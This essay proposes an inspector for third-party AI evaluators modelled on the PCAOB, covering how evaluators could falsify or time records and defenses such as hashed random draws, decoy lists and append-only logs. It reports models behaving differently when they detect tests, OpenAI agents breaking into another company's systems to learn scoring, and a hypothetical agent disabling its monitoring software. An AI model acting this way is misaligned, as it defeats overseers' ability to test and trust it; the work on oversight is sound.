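Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* describes Illinois's law as the strictest of the new state laws. It requires developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to get an independent audit every year, and it sets rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. The coalition is an advocacy group that offered input on the Illinois bill. Virginia has only ordered a study of how to license AI auditors. New York also has a frontier AI law. Like the laws in California and Illinois, it covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

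California comes closest to regulating the evaluators themselves. One of the two laws its governor signed on September 9 sets criteria for designating independent organizations to verify AI. The other creates a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029 and bars anyone unregistered from conducting a "covered AI audit" from that date, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Auditors will pay an annual fee, and the public will be able to report auditors' misconduct, according to a summary published by CalMatters.

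A complaints procedure could expose an evaluator that falsifies its records, if an insider reports it. But neither law appears to set up routine inspections of finished evaluations to check whether the evidence supports the report. The laws also define a covered audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, so METR's voluntary assessments of whether a model is dangerous may fall outside it. An earlier version of one bill would also have covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

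The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Act also requires organizations that certify certain high-risk AI systems, including some biometric ones, to get approval from a national authority, which then monitors them. This supervision is the closest equivalent to the PCAOB for AI, but it does not cover tests of frontier models. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review.

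So an evaluator that published a careless report in December 2026 would have to worry about its reputation, other researchers and perhaps the developer's displeasure, but not about an inspector.

### The proposal for an auditor of auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out the most detailed plan for changing this. They want independent auditors to check developers' claims about safety and security using confidential information, and to judge whole companies as well as individual models. They argue that companies should not be "checking their own homework", and point to the poor record of that approach in other industries.

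They propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit can prove. The lowest matches the best of current practice. At the next level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them and look at risk across the company. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, and only at the top one could an auditor rule out serious deception by the developer. Even good evaluations today therefore can't rule out that the developer misled the evaluator.

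Much of the plan comes from financial auditing and similar fields. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and standard contracts would keep developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. Brundage and colleagues are less willing to copy the practice of companies paying their own auditors, and want research into alternatives. They also think conclusions about AI should expire. A company's 2025 accounts do not change after the auditor signs them, but a model can change within days, so they want auditors to combine periodic reviews with continuous automated monitoring.

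They also recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could punish bad auditors by revoking their accreditation. Contributors to the paper include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some of the people who proposed the inspector would be subject to it. (They did not all necessarily endorse every recommendation.)

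The proposed waiting periods apply to people who move between developers and auditors. They would not cover a move like Sweet's in the KPMG case, from the inspector to the audit firm. The AI equivalent would be an evaluator hiring someone from the body that inspects evaluators.

### Developers that game their evaluators

The best-known gaming in AI so far is by developers, or at least benefits them. It corresponds to a company misleading its auditor.

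The simplest problem is that a model may have seen the test questions in training. OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of fixing software bugs, had lost its value, partly for this reason, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of a 500-question test on its own but has memorized the answers to 50 questions. It should get those 50 and about 270 of the other 450, for a score of 64 percent. This can happen without anyone cheating, because the questions may have been on websites that the developer used for training. Either way, the score is too high, and an evaluator without access to the training data may not be able to tell.

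A developer can also try many versions of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing its Llama 4 models. Some of this is ordinary product development, because the variants may really differ in quality, but the winner will also have been lucky. If 27 equally good variants each get a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points above the variants' true level. A company in Burnat and Davidson's simulation does much the same when it estimates one figure five times and reports the highest.

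The version tested may also differ from the version released, as if an auditor examined one set of accounts and the company published another. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high position on Chatbot Arena for its Maverick model, but the version tested was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the one released to the public. Meta mentioned this in its announcement, but the organization that runs the ranking said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

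More access should help with all of this, because an evaluator inside the company can look at training data and earlier versions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version comes too late to find some of the worst problems, which can arise while a developer is using a model internally. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the embedded work, but the argument is sound, since an evaluator that sees only the final model cannot know what an earlier one did.

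### AI systems that notice the test

An AI system may behave differently when it detects a test, whether or not its developer wants it to. Auditing has no close counterpart to this, since a ledger does not change when an auditor opens it. A closer comparison is with the hospitals where fewer patients died during inspections.

Models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behavior. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave worse in real work.

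In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems, apparently in large part to learn how the test was scored.

An inspector of evaluators would have to distinguish these problems from dishonesty by the evaluator. If a model passes a test and later causes harm, the evaluator may have been careless, or the developer or the model may have deceived the evaluator. The PCAOB faces a simpler version of this problem when a company's accounts turn out to be wrong. It asks whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion at the time. An inspector of evaluators could ask the same question, and could also check whether the evaluator looked for signs that the model had recognized the test.

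### How an evaluator could game its inspector

No AI evaluator is publicly known to have gamed an inspector, but this is weak evidence of honesty because evaluators have had no inspector to deceive. The audit cases suggest what might happen once inspection results affect who gets work.

An evaluator could first try to learn which of its evaluations the inspector will review, and it might not need a leak to do so. Suppose it produces five major reports a year and the inspector reviews two. If the inspector prefers the highest-stakes work, the evaluator can guess that it will choose reports on the newest and most capable models. Even if the inspector chooses at random, each report has a 40 percent chance of selection, and the evaluator could feasibly polish all five files. Heber Maughan's very small firm was in much the same position.

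The developer could also leak the inspector's selection. When evaluators work on the developer's own computers, as Transluce will at OpenAI, much of the evaluation record will probably stay there. An inspector would need the developer's help to see it, so the developer would learn which evaluation the inspector had chosen. It might then warn the evaluator, especially if the evaluator had concluded that the developer's model was safe. The PCAOB has less of this problem because it gets its files from the audit firm.

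Leaks through friends and job changes also seem likely. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work from the same research center as METR. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this disclosure and argues that accountants' rules on conflicts of interest would probably require METR to recuse itself. Gyges is a harsh critic, and nothing suggests that METR has slanted its findings. But an AI assurance inspector would have to hire from the same small group of experts. Wada leaked the PCAOB's lists to a friend who had moved to KPMG, and friendships like theirs would be common in AI evaluation.

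Once the evaluator knows or guesses the choice, it can rewrite the evaluation record. This may be easier than rewriting an audit file, because a test can be run again. Suppose a report states that a model completed 50 of 100 tasks, but the evaluator ran only a few and guessed the rest. The model really has a 40 percent chance of completing each task on each attempt. If the evaluator now runs every task twice, the model should complete about 64 of them at least once. The evaluator can pick 50 of those successes, add 50 failures and file them as the original run. (This would not work if the model always completed the same 40 tasks and always failed the others.)

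Maughan had to invent tick marks for tests that may never have happened. In this example, every transcript would be real output from the right model and only the dates and the selection would be false, so an inspector who read the transcripts closely would find nothing wrong with them.

An evaluator could also game the inspection of a report that found no problem. The report might say that the evaluator searched hard for ways to make a model deceive its users and found none. If the search was brief, the team could do a longer one after learning of the inspection and file it as part of the original. The longer search may even confirm the conclusion, but the developer could have released the model weeks earlier, relying on a search that had not yet happened.

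Evaluators could also delete doubts from their files, as Deloitte Brazil did. If a researcher noted that the model had probably recognized the test and the published report left this out, an inspector who read the note would ask hard questions. Deleting that one line would make the file look more consistent. AI tools can also write convincing notes for a whole project in minutes, so an evaluator could fake its records without relying on a junior employee to type up false minutes and risking that the employee later tells a tribunal.

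Faking staff competence is a more distant risk because evaluators do not yet have to pass a standard exam. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program with different grades and specialties. If it relies on online tests, candidates can ask an AI for the answers, as the KPMG Australia partner did, and evaluators' daily work with AI should make this especially easy. An evaluator could also name well-known experts to win accreditation or a developer's approval, then leave most of the work to less experienced staff or AI agents. An inspector would have to check more than the names on the report to notice this.

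### A few evaluators with a few clients

The comparison with auditing is weaker in other respects. The PCAOB can inspect 64 audits at each of the largest firms. METR has piloted risk assessments with five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon), and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four companies in one exercise. With so few evaluations, a deficiency rate would mean almost nothing, because one bad evaluation out of four gives a rate of 25 percent. However, an inspector might be able to examine every major evaluation, and then nobody could leak which ones had been selected for inspection.

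A small market also makes it harder to punish an evaluator. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If an inspector suspended it, both companies would lose an evaluator they could not easily replace. The Big Four audit firms are partly protected from punishment for the same reason.

The evaluators' incentives differ too. An audit firm earns fees from the companies it audits. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs, and METR has received access and free model use from the developers it works with. METR's investigation of the July incident involved about $400,000 worth of model use at OpenAI's expense, according to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

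Evaluators that do not depend on fees should find it easier to deliver bad news. But an evaluator that loses a developer's goodwill also loses access to that developer's unreleased models, whereas a large audit firm can lose one client and still have hundreds of others. Depending on developers for access mainly gives evaluators a reason to go easy on them, but it could also lead evaluators to hide things from an inspector, such as the first draft of a finding they had softened to keep their access.

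### Tests that can be repeated, until the model is gone

An AI inspector could rerun an evaluator's test with the same model, prompts and settings, whereas a PCAOB inspector cannot go back in June to count the inventory a warehouse held in December. A rerun could expose invented scores even if the evaluator's file looked in order. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests matter alongside access.

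A repeat is not always conclusive, however. AI systems' answers vary from run to run, so even an honest evaluator's score will rarely be exactly the same twice. If a model has a 40 percent chance of completing each of 100 tasks, two honest runs will differ by 10 or more tasks about one time in six. A larger gap might mean the evaluator lied, but the developer might also have changed the model without changing its name, so the inspector would need to know exactly which version the evaluator tested.

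That version may no longer exist. Developers often replace and withdraw models, and evaluators inside a company may test versions from the middle of training that nobody intended to keep. Once a version is gone, the evaluation record is the only evidence, and the inspector, like the PCAOB, has to decide whether to believe what is in the file. An AI inspector that worked as slowly as the PCAOB would often be judging tests of models that nobody could run any more.

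Confidentiality could stop an inspector from checking an evaluation even while the model still exists. Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's November conclusions. An inspector could check this work only if the developer, as well as the evaluator, had to give it access.

### No agreed standard to inspect against

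When the PCAOB reports a deficiency, it can cite an auditing standard that the firm did not meet. AI evaluation has no settled equivalent. The main American framework for managing AI risk, which a federal standards agency published in 2023, is voluntary. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Readers should be able to learn from this how much freedom Transluce had, but not whether it used the right tests.

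Experts don't agree on the tests either. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and finds little agreement about which risks matter most. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed the California laws partly because national and international standards were still developing. It was right that the standards were not ready, though it had an obvious interest in delay.

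Methods for auditing AI are unsettled. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents for audits that examine how an AI system works with other components and its surroundings, rather than the model alone, and kept 58. About two-thirds of these proposed or outlined a way of auditing rather than applying an existing one, and the proposals took more than 28 forms. Only 29 percent dealt with general-purpose, generative or multimodal AI, and healthcare was the most common application. The search ended in November 2024, before most of the work described here, so the field has probably matured since. The review covers only this kind of audit and contains little about the tests METR and Apollo run.

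Without agreed standards, an inspector's criticism of an evaluation might only be a different opinion about how to test AI. The evaluator could defend almost any choice as reasonable, including one it made after seeing the results. Lenient inspectors would also be hard to detect, because nobody could say what they should have found. As in the Maughan case, though, an inspector could still act against false records, such as backdated transcripts, even if nobody agreed on how many transcripts the evaluator should have had.

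## Choosing what to inspect so that the choice cannot leak or be predicted

If an AI assurance inspector kept its list of planned inspections the way the PCAOB did in 2015, the firms it inspects would probably learn what was on it in the same ways. Sweet copied the PCAOB's list when he left for KPMG, Wada read a later list to a friend at KPMG after missing a promotion, and KPMG's consultant used stolen selection criteria to predict the next list. These routes need different defenses, and the PCAOB's fixes addressed only some of them.

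### What the PCAOB changed after the leak

The PCAOB said in its *Statement on DOJ Charges and SEC Enforcement Actions* that it reviewed and reinforced its safeguards as soon as it learned of the leak in 2017, but it did not say how it reinforced them. Clayton (2018), then the SEC's chairman, said in *Statement on Charges Against Former KPMG and PCAOB Personnel* that he had asked the PCAOB's new chairman to review that work and go further if necessary.

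The fullest account of what followed is Kalorama Legal Services' *Report on the Corporate Governance of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2021). The SEC commissioned it from Kalorama, a law firm co-founded by a former SEC chairman, and the firm interviewed 54 people. Interviewees reported that fewer staff could now see the full inspection list. New software tagged documents so that their movements could be traced, and the technology office could investigate irregular activity.

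The PCAOB also "archives audit files" before anyone can access the list and the planned focus areas. The report does not make clear whose files these are. Archiving the audit firms' files would have made the 2016 leak nearly useless, because KPMG could no longer have edited the bank files, but archiving the PCAOB's own copies would have changed little.

Kalorama Legal Services also found that the PCAOB's document libraries recorded who opened what, but nobody watched those records in real time. Nothing stopped staff from emailing documents out, and no policy expressly barred them from forwarding confidential papers to their personal accounts. Holder had used a personal account to send Sweet a confidential document in 2015. These findings concerned libraries used mainly by the board, and the system that holds inspection plans may have been tighter. According to the PCAOB's *Summaries of IOPA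 Performance Reviews*, its internal watchdog completed a review of user access in January 2022, so some of the gaps may have closed since.

The PCAOB was slow to reform its ethics rules. Its new chief ethics officer started in May 2019, more than two years after KPMG reported the leak, and worked without an assistant for most of her time there. In January 2021 the board had still not formally considered her draft of a new code.

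### Drawing late and splitting the list

An AI inspector should choose its sample only after evaluators have sealed the records of the evaluations it might pick, so that there is no list to copy before then. When Sweet left the PCAOB in April 2015, its plans for the whole year were already in a database. If the PCAOB had waited to choose its sample in 2016, Wada would have had no names to read out until KPMG had locked the files.

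Waiting to draw which evaluations to inspect makes planning harder. An inspector that learns on Monday that it needs an expert in biological-weapons tests by Thursday may not find one. It can reduce the problem by hiring for the whole range of evaluations it might draw, but some specialists will sometimes be idle. A late draw fails if evaluators can still edit their records afterward or can predict which evaluations will be drawn.

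Once the sample exists, each inspection team should see only its own part. This would have stopped Wada in 2016, since he was working on another firm's inspections when, by Sweet's account, he opened the KPMG schedule, but it would not have stopped Sweet, who was on the KPMG team. The drawback is that fewer people can notice a mistake, such as two teams planning to question the same developer in the same week.

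The inspector can also split the secret number that determines the sample, called the seed, among several officers. Suppose the seed is 7 and three officers hold the digits 4, 9 and 4. These add up to 17, and the last digit of the total is the seed. Two officers who pool their digits learn nothing about the seed, because the third digit could be anything from 0 to 9. A real seed would be far longer. If one officer loses their share, the draw cannot go ahead. Other schemes let any two of the three officers rebuild the seed, but then two dishonest officers are enough to leak it.

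### Logs and marked copies

An access log would have shown anyone who checked it that an inspector on another team had opened KPMG's schedule. When someone without permission tries to open a restricted document in the PCAOB's board libraries, the system emails the office in charge, identifying the person and the document. An AI inspector should do the same for its sample and have someone outside the inspection teams read the alerts. Logs offer little protection against people who are entitled to see the sample, since opening it is part of their job.

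Marked copies can identify a leaker among those people. Suppose six inspectors have to see the list. The inspector's security officer picks four decoys, which are real evaluations that nobody intends to review, and adds two to each copy. Four decoys make six different pairs, so every copy can have its own. If the evaluator then starts tidying the records of decoys 1 and 3, that points to the one person whose copy included both. This works even if the leaker reads the names out over the phone, as Wada did.

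But Wada read out only 13 names. A partial leak that included one decoy would narrow the search to three people, and a leak without any decoys would not narrow it at all. Two leakers who compared lists could strike out the names that differed. The inspector also needs to see which records the evaluator opens, and a careful evaluator would open many others as cover, much as Britt wrote to the partners on all 35 bank audits to hide his interest in seven.

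Decoys waste some preparation and require the inspector to deceive its own staff, which could also do harm. In 2018 the PCAOB's new board removed seven senior officials without telling the rest of the staff why, and Kalorama Legal Services describes an atmosphere of "fear and distrust". The board had good reasons to want new people after the scandal. But Wada leaked after he decided that the PCAOB had treated him badly, and a reform that makes more employees feel that way could make leaks more likely. An inspector can't prevent every grievance, but it can explain its promotion decisions and limit everyone's access in advance, so that it doesn't have to guess who is resentful.

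Colleagues also need a safe way to report suspicions. The PCAOB set up an anonymous hotline, but it did not allow two-way anonymous conversations, so people who used it could not get updates. Some employees may not have trusted it.

### Staff who move to evaluators

The PCAOB has had rules on conflicts, confidential information and later employment since it adopted its *Ethics Code* in 2003. After the leak, it also imposed a one-year ban on senior staff seeking jobs with the firms they inspect, according to MLex's *PCAOB imposes one-year revolving door ban after alleged KPMG leak*. It presumably did this through a staff policy, because the code had barely changed by 2021.

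If Sweet had had to wait a year before joining KPMG, his copy of the 2015 list would have been useless to the firm. The selection criteria would still have been useful, so an inspector should change them regularly. The waiting rule must also cover staff below the most senior ranks. Holder and Wada were both inspections leaders, and a ban limited to "senior" staff might not have applied to them.

Waiting periods don't stop leaks from a friend who still works for the inspector, but they make a job like the one Wada wanted at KPMG less tempting. An AI inspector should also require staff to report their first conversation about a job with an evaluator or developer, and should remove their access to anything about that organization the same day. Evaluators should have to report these conversations too, since an employee who is prepared to leak is unlikely to report them.

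Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. An inspector should also set waiting periods for moves in either direction between itself and the evaluators it inspects. A researcher who joins from an evaluator should not inspect that evaluator for at least a year, because the researcher may have done the work under review.

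The main difficulty is recruitment, because AI evaluation is a small field and experts may refuse a job that keeps them out of it for a year afterwards. The inspector could pay them to wait. That would cost about $240,000 for someone on Sweet's PCAOB salary, and AI researchers often earn more. The expense seems worthwhile for the few people who know the selection criteria, but probably not for everyone.

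### A draw that anyone can check

Random selection protects against an evaluator that has worked out the inspector's formula. The PCAOB was considering it before the leak came to light. In December 2015 its chairman, James Doty, asked whether some randomization would help the board judge how common audit deficiencies were (Whitehouse, 2015). But outsiders have to trust that the PCAOB's random picks really are random, because the process is confidential.

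An inspector can use a hash to let the public check the draw without letting anyone predict it. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same code, and a small change to the text gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a common method, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its code. So if the inspector publishes the hash of its seed in January and the seed itself in July, anyone can confirm that it did not switch seeds.

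The seed must be long and random. If it had only six digits, an evaluator could hash all million possibilities on a laptop and find the one that matched.

Suppose five evaluators together complete 60 evaluations a year, 15 each quarter, and the inspector can review 20 a year. Each quarter, the inspector shortlists the five evaluations it considers riskiest and picks two of them by lot. It then draws three more from the remaining 13. The first quarter might run like this.

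| Date | What happens | Who could know the sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 5 | The inspector publishes the hash of its seed and names a public lottery draw in April | Nobody |
| March 31 | The register closes with 15 numbered evaluations, whose records the evaluators have sealed | Nobody |
| April 7 | The inspector fixes its shortlist and publishes a hash of it | Nobody |
| April 10 | The lottery numbers come out | Only someone with the whole seed |
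| April 13 | Three officers combine their parts of the seed, and inspectors request the records that morning | The inspection teams, then the evaluators |
| July 1 | The inspector publishes the seed | Everyone |

For each evaluation in the draw, a computer joins the seed, the lottery numbers and the evaluation's number into one piece of text and hashes it to produce a ticket. The two shortlisted evaluations with the lowest tickets are the risk-based picks. The computer then adds an extra word to the text to make new tickets for the other 13, and the three lowest are the random picks. In July, anyone with the register and the seed can repeat the calculation. The inspector needs a new seed every quarter because it has published the old one.

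The lottery numbers are there to stop the inspector from rigging the draw. Without them, an inspector that wanted to spare a friendly evaluator could try different seeds in January until it found one that left out that evaluator's entries on the register. If the evaluator had three of the 13 evaluations in the random draw, about 42 percent of seeds would spare it, so two or three attempts would usually be enough. The inspector can't do this if it has to commit to its seed months before anyone knows the lottery numbers.

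The inspector could still claim in April to have lost the seed and ask for another draw. An outside body, such as a court, could prevent this by holding a sealed copy of the seed. Evaluators could also cheat, by leaving a weak evaluation off the register. They should therefore have to register each evaluation before it starts, and the inspector should compare the register with developers' records of who had access to their models.

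Under these rules, an evaluation on the shortlist has a 54 percent chance of review and any other has a 23 percent chance. As in Burnat and Davidson's simulation, the inspector can publish its rules as long as it hides the draw.

The shortlist is harder to make public. If the inspector published it every quarter, evaluators could gradually work out what the inspector considers risky, much as KPMG's consultant tried to do. The inspector could instead show the shortlist to an outside auditor, who would check it against the April hash, and publish it a few years later. Until then, the public could check the three random picks but would have to rely on the auditor for the other two. The inspector would also have to add a long random string to the list before hashing it, because there are only 3,003 ways to choose five evaluations from 15 and evaluators could otherwise find the list by trying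 them all.

Most of the random picks will be minor evaluations, and the inspector's time would do more good on dangerous models. Giving minor evaluations a shorter check would partly solve this. If a short check takes three days and a full review takes 15, the year's 12 random picks would use 36 of 156 inspection days, or 23 percent. An evaluator with three evaluations in the random draw each quarter would then have only about a 3 percent chance of not being picked all year. Random selection can also find evaluations that look minor only because the evaluator missed something, which selecting by risk would never do.

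### When every major evaluation expects a review

Perhaps ten of the 60 evaluations would cover the most capable new models. An inspector would want to review nearly all of those ten, and the evaluators would know it. The PCAOB has a similar problem with small audit firms, and may review all their public-company audits, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2019). Reviewing everything leaves no selection to leak, but it lets evaluators prepare every file.

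The inspector can still keep evaluators from predicting what it will check inside each file. A major report might make 40 claims, based on 2,000 test runs with three versions of a model. The inspector could use its seed to draw five claims, 60 runs and one model version. It should always add the main safety claim, since the public relies on that one most.

If the evaluator had invented 5 percent of the runs, a random sample of 60 would include at least one invented run about 95 percent of the time. If it had invented 1 percent, the chance would be about 45 percent. The inspector would still have to recognize the run as invented. If the evaluator had tested only one of the three versions properly and guessed the results for the other two, a random draw would pick a guessed version two times out of three.

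Keeping the selection secret makes cheating more work. If checking and repairing a run takes 15 minutes, an evaluator that knows which 60 runs the inspector will open needs 15 hours, while one that doesn't know needs 500 hours to go through all 2,000. AI tools could cut both figures, so the draw also depends on a list of runs that the evaluator can no longer change. The developer must also keep every tested version of the model until the inspector has drawn one.

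An inspector that checks only five claims drawn at random may miss that the whole evaluation addressed the wrong question, so someone still has to read the entire report.

### Arriving with little or no notice

Auditors such as Maughan rewrote their files in the time between notice and inspection. Drug regulation offers some evidence on what happens when inspectors give little or no notice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually arrives unannounced at American drug plants but has traditionally given foreign ones weeks of warning. In 2014 it began a trial of short-notice and unannounced inspections in India. The journalist Katherine Eban reports in *Bottle of Lies* (2019) that the rate of the most serious inspection findings rose by almost 60 percent. At one plant, inspectors came on a Sunday, a day before the company expected them, and found staff in the laboratory backdating documents.

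Surprise may not explain the whole increase. Indian drug makers were already under suspicion after a series of scandals, so inspectors may have looked harder or chosen worse plants. The backdating is more persuasive because inspectors caught it in progress, and by Monday the same papers might have looked normal. The FDA ended the trial in 2015, but in May 2025 it announced it would expand unannounced inspections abroad.

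An inspector of AI evaluators would rarely need to visit, because it reviews finished work and only has to collect the records before anyone can change them. It could request the sealed record at nine in the morning and require a copy by noon.

Surprise inspections can disrupt evaluators' work. A small team may be days from finishing tests that a developer needs before releasing a model, and answering an inspector's questions could delay a warning about that model. To limit the disruption, the inspector can first copy a sealed record, which should take little of the team's time, and leave the interviews for a day or two. A longer delay would help the team rehearse, but rehearsed answers do less damage if the inspector already has the record.

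Confidentiality is the harder problem. Much of the evidence will be on developers' computers, and a developer can't let a stranger into its systems on three hours' notice, so access has to be arranged before the draw. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to part of an audit team on the developer's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. An inspector could clear a few people at every developer at the start of each year and keep a secure room available there, so that access is ready before anyone knows what will be inspected. More outsiders would then have access to valuable secrets, including at developers they may not visit that year, and developers will probably want to keep the number small.

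To keep developers from tipping off evaluators, the inspector could ask for all 15 sealed records each quarter and open only the five it had drawn. Britt used the same trick with the 35 bank audits. If a developer holds up a request for more than a day or two, the inspector should say so in its public report, because the delay gives the evaluator advance warning.

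## Evaluation records that cannot be quietly changed, and staff tests that are hard to fake

Even if the inspector waits until late to choose which evaluations to review, an AI evaluator that has reported on a famous new model will expect a review and could tidy its file weeks before the choice is made. The inspector therefore needs to be able to see any change the evaluator made to the file after publishing its report, whatever the reason.

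### What the evaluation record must hold

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their work well enough for another auditor to repeat it and verify the results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists in detail what this requires for behavioral experiments on AI systems, and most of the list applies equally to safety tests. The table combines both sources and adds a few items an inspector would need.

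| Part of the record | What to keep |
| --- | --- |
| Model | The exact version, the date and the route of access ("GPT-4" is not enough) |
| Access terms | What the developer allowed, refused and paid for |
| Prompts | The complete text, word for word, because small changes in wording can change a model's behavior |
| Settings | Randomness settings, limits on time and length, and rules for retries |
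| Runs | Every run, including pilots, crashes and discarded runs, with the reason for discarding each |
| Transcripts | Everything that went into the model and came out of it |
| Scoring | The scoring code, and the prompt and version of any AI model used as a grader |
| Human judgments | Each grader's original score and the reason for any later change |
| Drafts | Every draft the developer saw, its comments and the evaluator's replies |

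An evaluator would most like to leave discarded runs and pilots out of the file. Vaccaro simulated a study of whether AI models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift estimates toward a number just seen. She varied the model, the wording, the treatment of outliers and a few other choices, which gave 2,430 versions of the study. Some showed strong anchoring, some none, and some the reverse. An evaluator could use the same freedom to make a dangerous model look safe without falsifying any transcripts, and a file that held only the final version would look fine.

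### Making later changes visible

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an AI agent will switch off the software that monitors it.

On April 1, before testing begins, the evaluator writes a plan that specifies the model version, the prompts, the number of runs (20) and when the team may throw a run out. The evaluator sends a hash of the plan to an outside body, which can later use it to check whether the plan has changed. The hash doesn't reveal the text, so the developer can't study the plan and train the model to pass. Vaccaro's template would also require the evaluator to disclose any pilot tests. It allows later changes to the plan if the evaluator discloses and justifies them.

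The evaluator runs the test from April 6 to April 10, and software writes each run to an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no edits. Each of the 20 entries includes the hash of the entry before it, so entry 7 includes the hash of entry 6. Tools for this already exist, such as the small Python library that Nakrani (2026) describes in *AuditWeave*.

The agent switches off its monitoring in runs 6, 11 and 17. The team decides, for no good reason, that these runs don't count, and reports on May 4 that the agent always left its monitoring alone. On the same day, the team sends the outside body the hash of entry 20. From then on, the team may only add entries, each with a date, an author and a reason, much as auditing standards require after the documentation deadline.

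On June 15 the evaluator learns that inspectors will collect the file the next morning. Three runs in the file contradict the report, and someone deletes them that night.

| What the evaluator does on June 15 | What the inspector sees on June 16 |
| --- | --- |
| Deletes the three entries and nothing else | Entries 7, 12 and 18 include hashes of entries that are not there |
| Deletes them, renumbers the rest and recalculates every hash | A consistent log of 17 runs, but its last hash doesn't match the one from May 4 |
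| Keeps all 20 and adds a note that a server fault spoiled three of them | A log that matches up to entry 20, then a note dated June 15 |

The second row shows why the outside body matters. Recalculating the hashes takes a computer less than a second, so a log that stays with the evaluator proves very little. A bare chain also fails to show when entries are missing from the end. *PerceptFence* (2026) acknowledges this gap in its own design for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, which detects edited or reordered entries but accepts a log that is empty or has its end cut off. If the agent had misbehaved in runs 18 to 20, the evaluator could have cut those three off and left a valid chain of 17. The hash from May 4 would expose that too, and so would the plan, which called for 20 runs.

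In the third row, the evaluator did nothing wrong by adding the note. The inspector can read all 20 transcripts and ask for evidence of the server fault from April.

A mismatched hash shows that the file changed but not always how. In the second row, the inspector knows that something is missing but can't tell which runs or what happened in them. If the evaluator had sent the outside body a hash after every run, the first mismatch would be at entry 6. A sealed copy of the whole log would be better, though developers may not want another copy of confidential transcripts to exist. The evaluator could also publish its hashes so that nobody would have to trust the outside body to keep them honestly. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) draws a similar lesson from software signing, where a signature has little practical use without outside proof of identity and public records that others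 can monitor.

Sometimes an evaluator has a good reason to destroy part of a record, such as a transcript that explains how to make a pathogen. The log can hold a hash of each transcript while the transcripts are stored separately. If the evaluator destroys a transcript, its hash stays in the log, next to a dated explanation.

### Runs that never reach the log

None of this helps if the record was already false when the evaluator sealed it. If the agent switches off its monitoring in 15 percent of runs, an evaluator needs only about 24 runs to get 20 where the monitoring stays on. It could log those 20 and leave out the rest. The log would contain the number of runs the plan required, and every hash would match. An evaluator could also log made-up transcripts. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can always lie, but argues that a public plan makes lying riskier.

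The inspector needs a second record that the evaluator doesn't control. The developer's servers usually record each request, so if they show 24 runs and the evaluator's log shows 20, the evaluator has to explain the other four. But a developer that is pleased with the result has no reason to mention the difference, so developers should have to send the inspector their usage records for every evaluation.

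Special hardware could make it harder to pass off invented transcripts as real. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes running the AI inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that signs a statement of what it ran. The proposal is for scoring grant applications, but the same checks would suit safety tests. An outsider could confirm that the environment loaded the approved model, prompt and scoring rules, and that nobody altered the output afterwards. If an evaluator reported 20 runs, the signed statements would prove that those runs took place, but the evaluator could still have left other runs out of the report.

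Registering the plan in advance probably helps most when evaluators are honest but hoping for a particular result. Vaccaro points to evidence from the social sciences that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results than other studies, though part of the difference may be because careful researchers are more likely to preregister. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that researchers in other fields say preregistration adds stress and lengthens projects, but still recommend it. The paper also notes that AI research venues did not require it.

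I think preregistration is useful for AI evaluators even when their tests are cheap and quick, because outsiders usually can't rerun them. Some economists have argued that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone can run it again. Vaccaro replies that the low cost lets a researcher try fifty versions and report one.

A few AI researchers already work this way. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a paper on a system for generating personalized content, fixed its data, scoring rules and stopping rules before the formal test and kept every failed attempt. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, lists its departures from a time-stamped public plan. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) cites a preregistration protocol written for AI evaluations.

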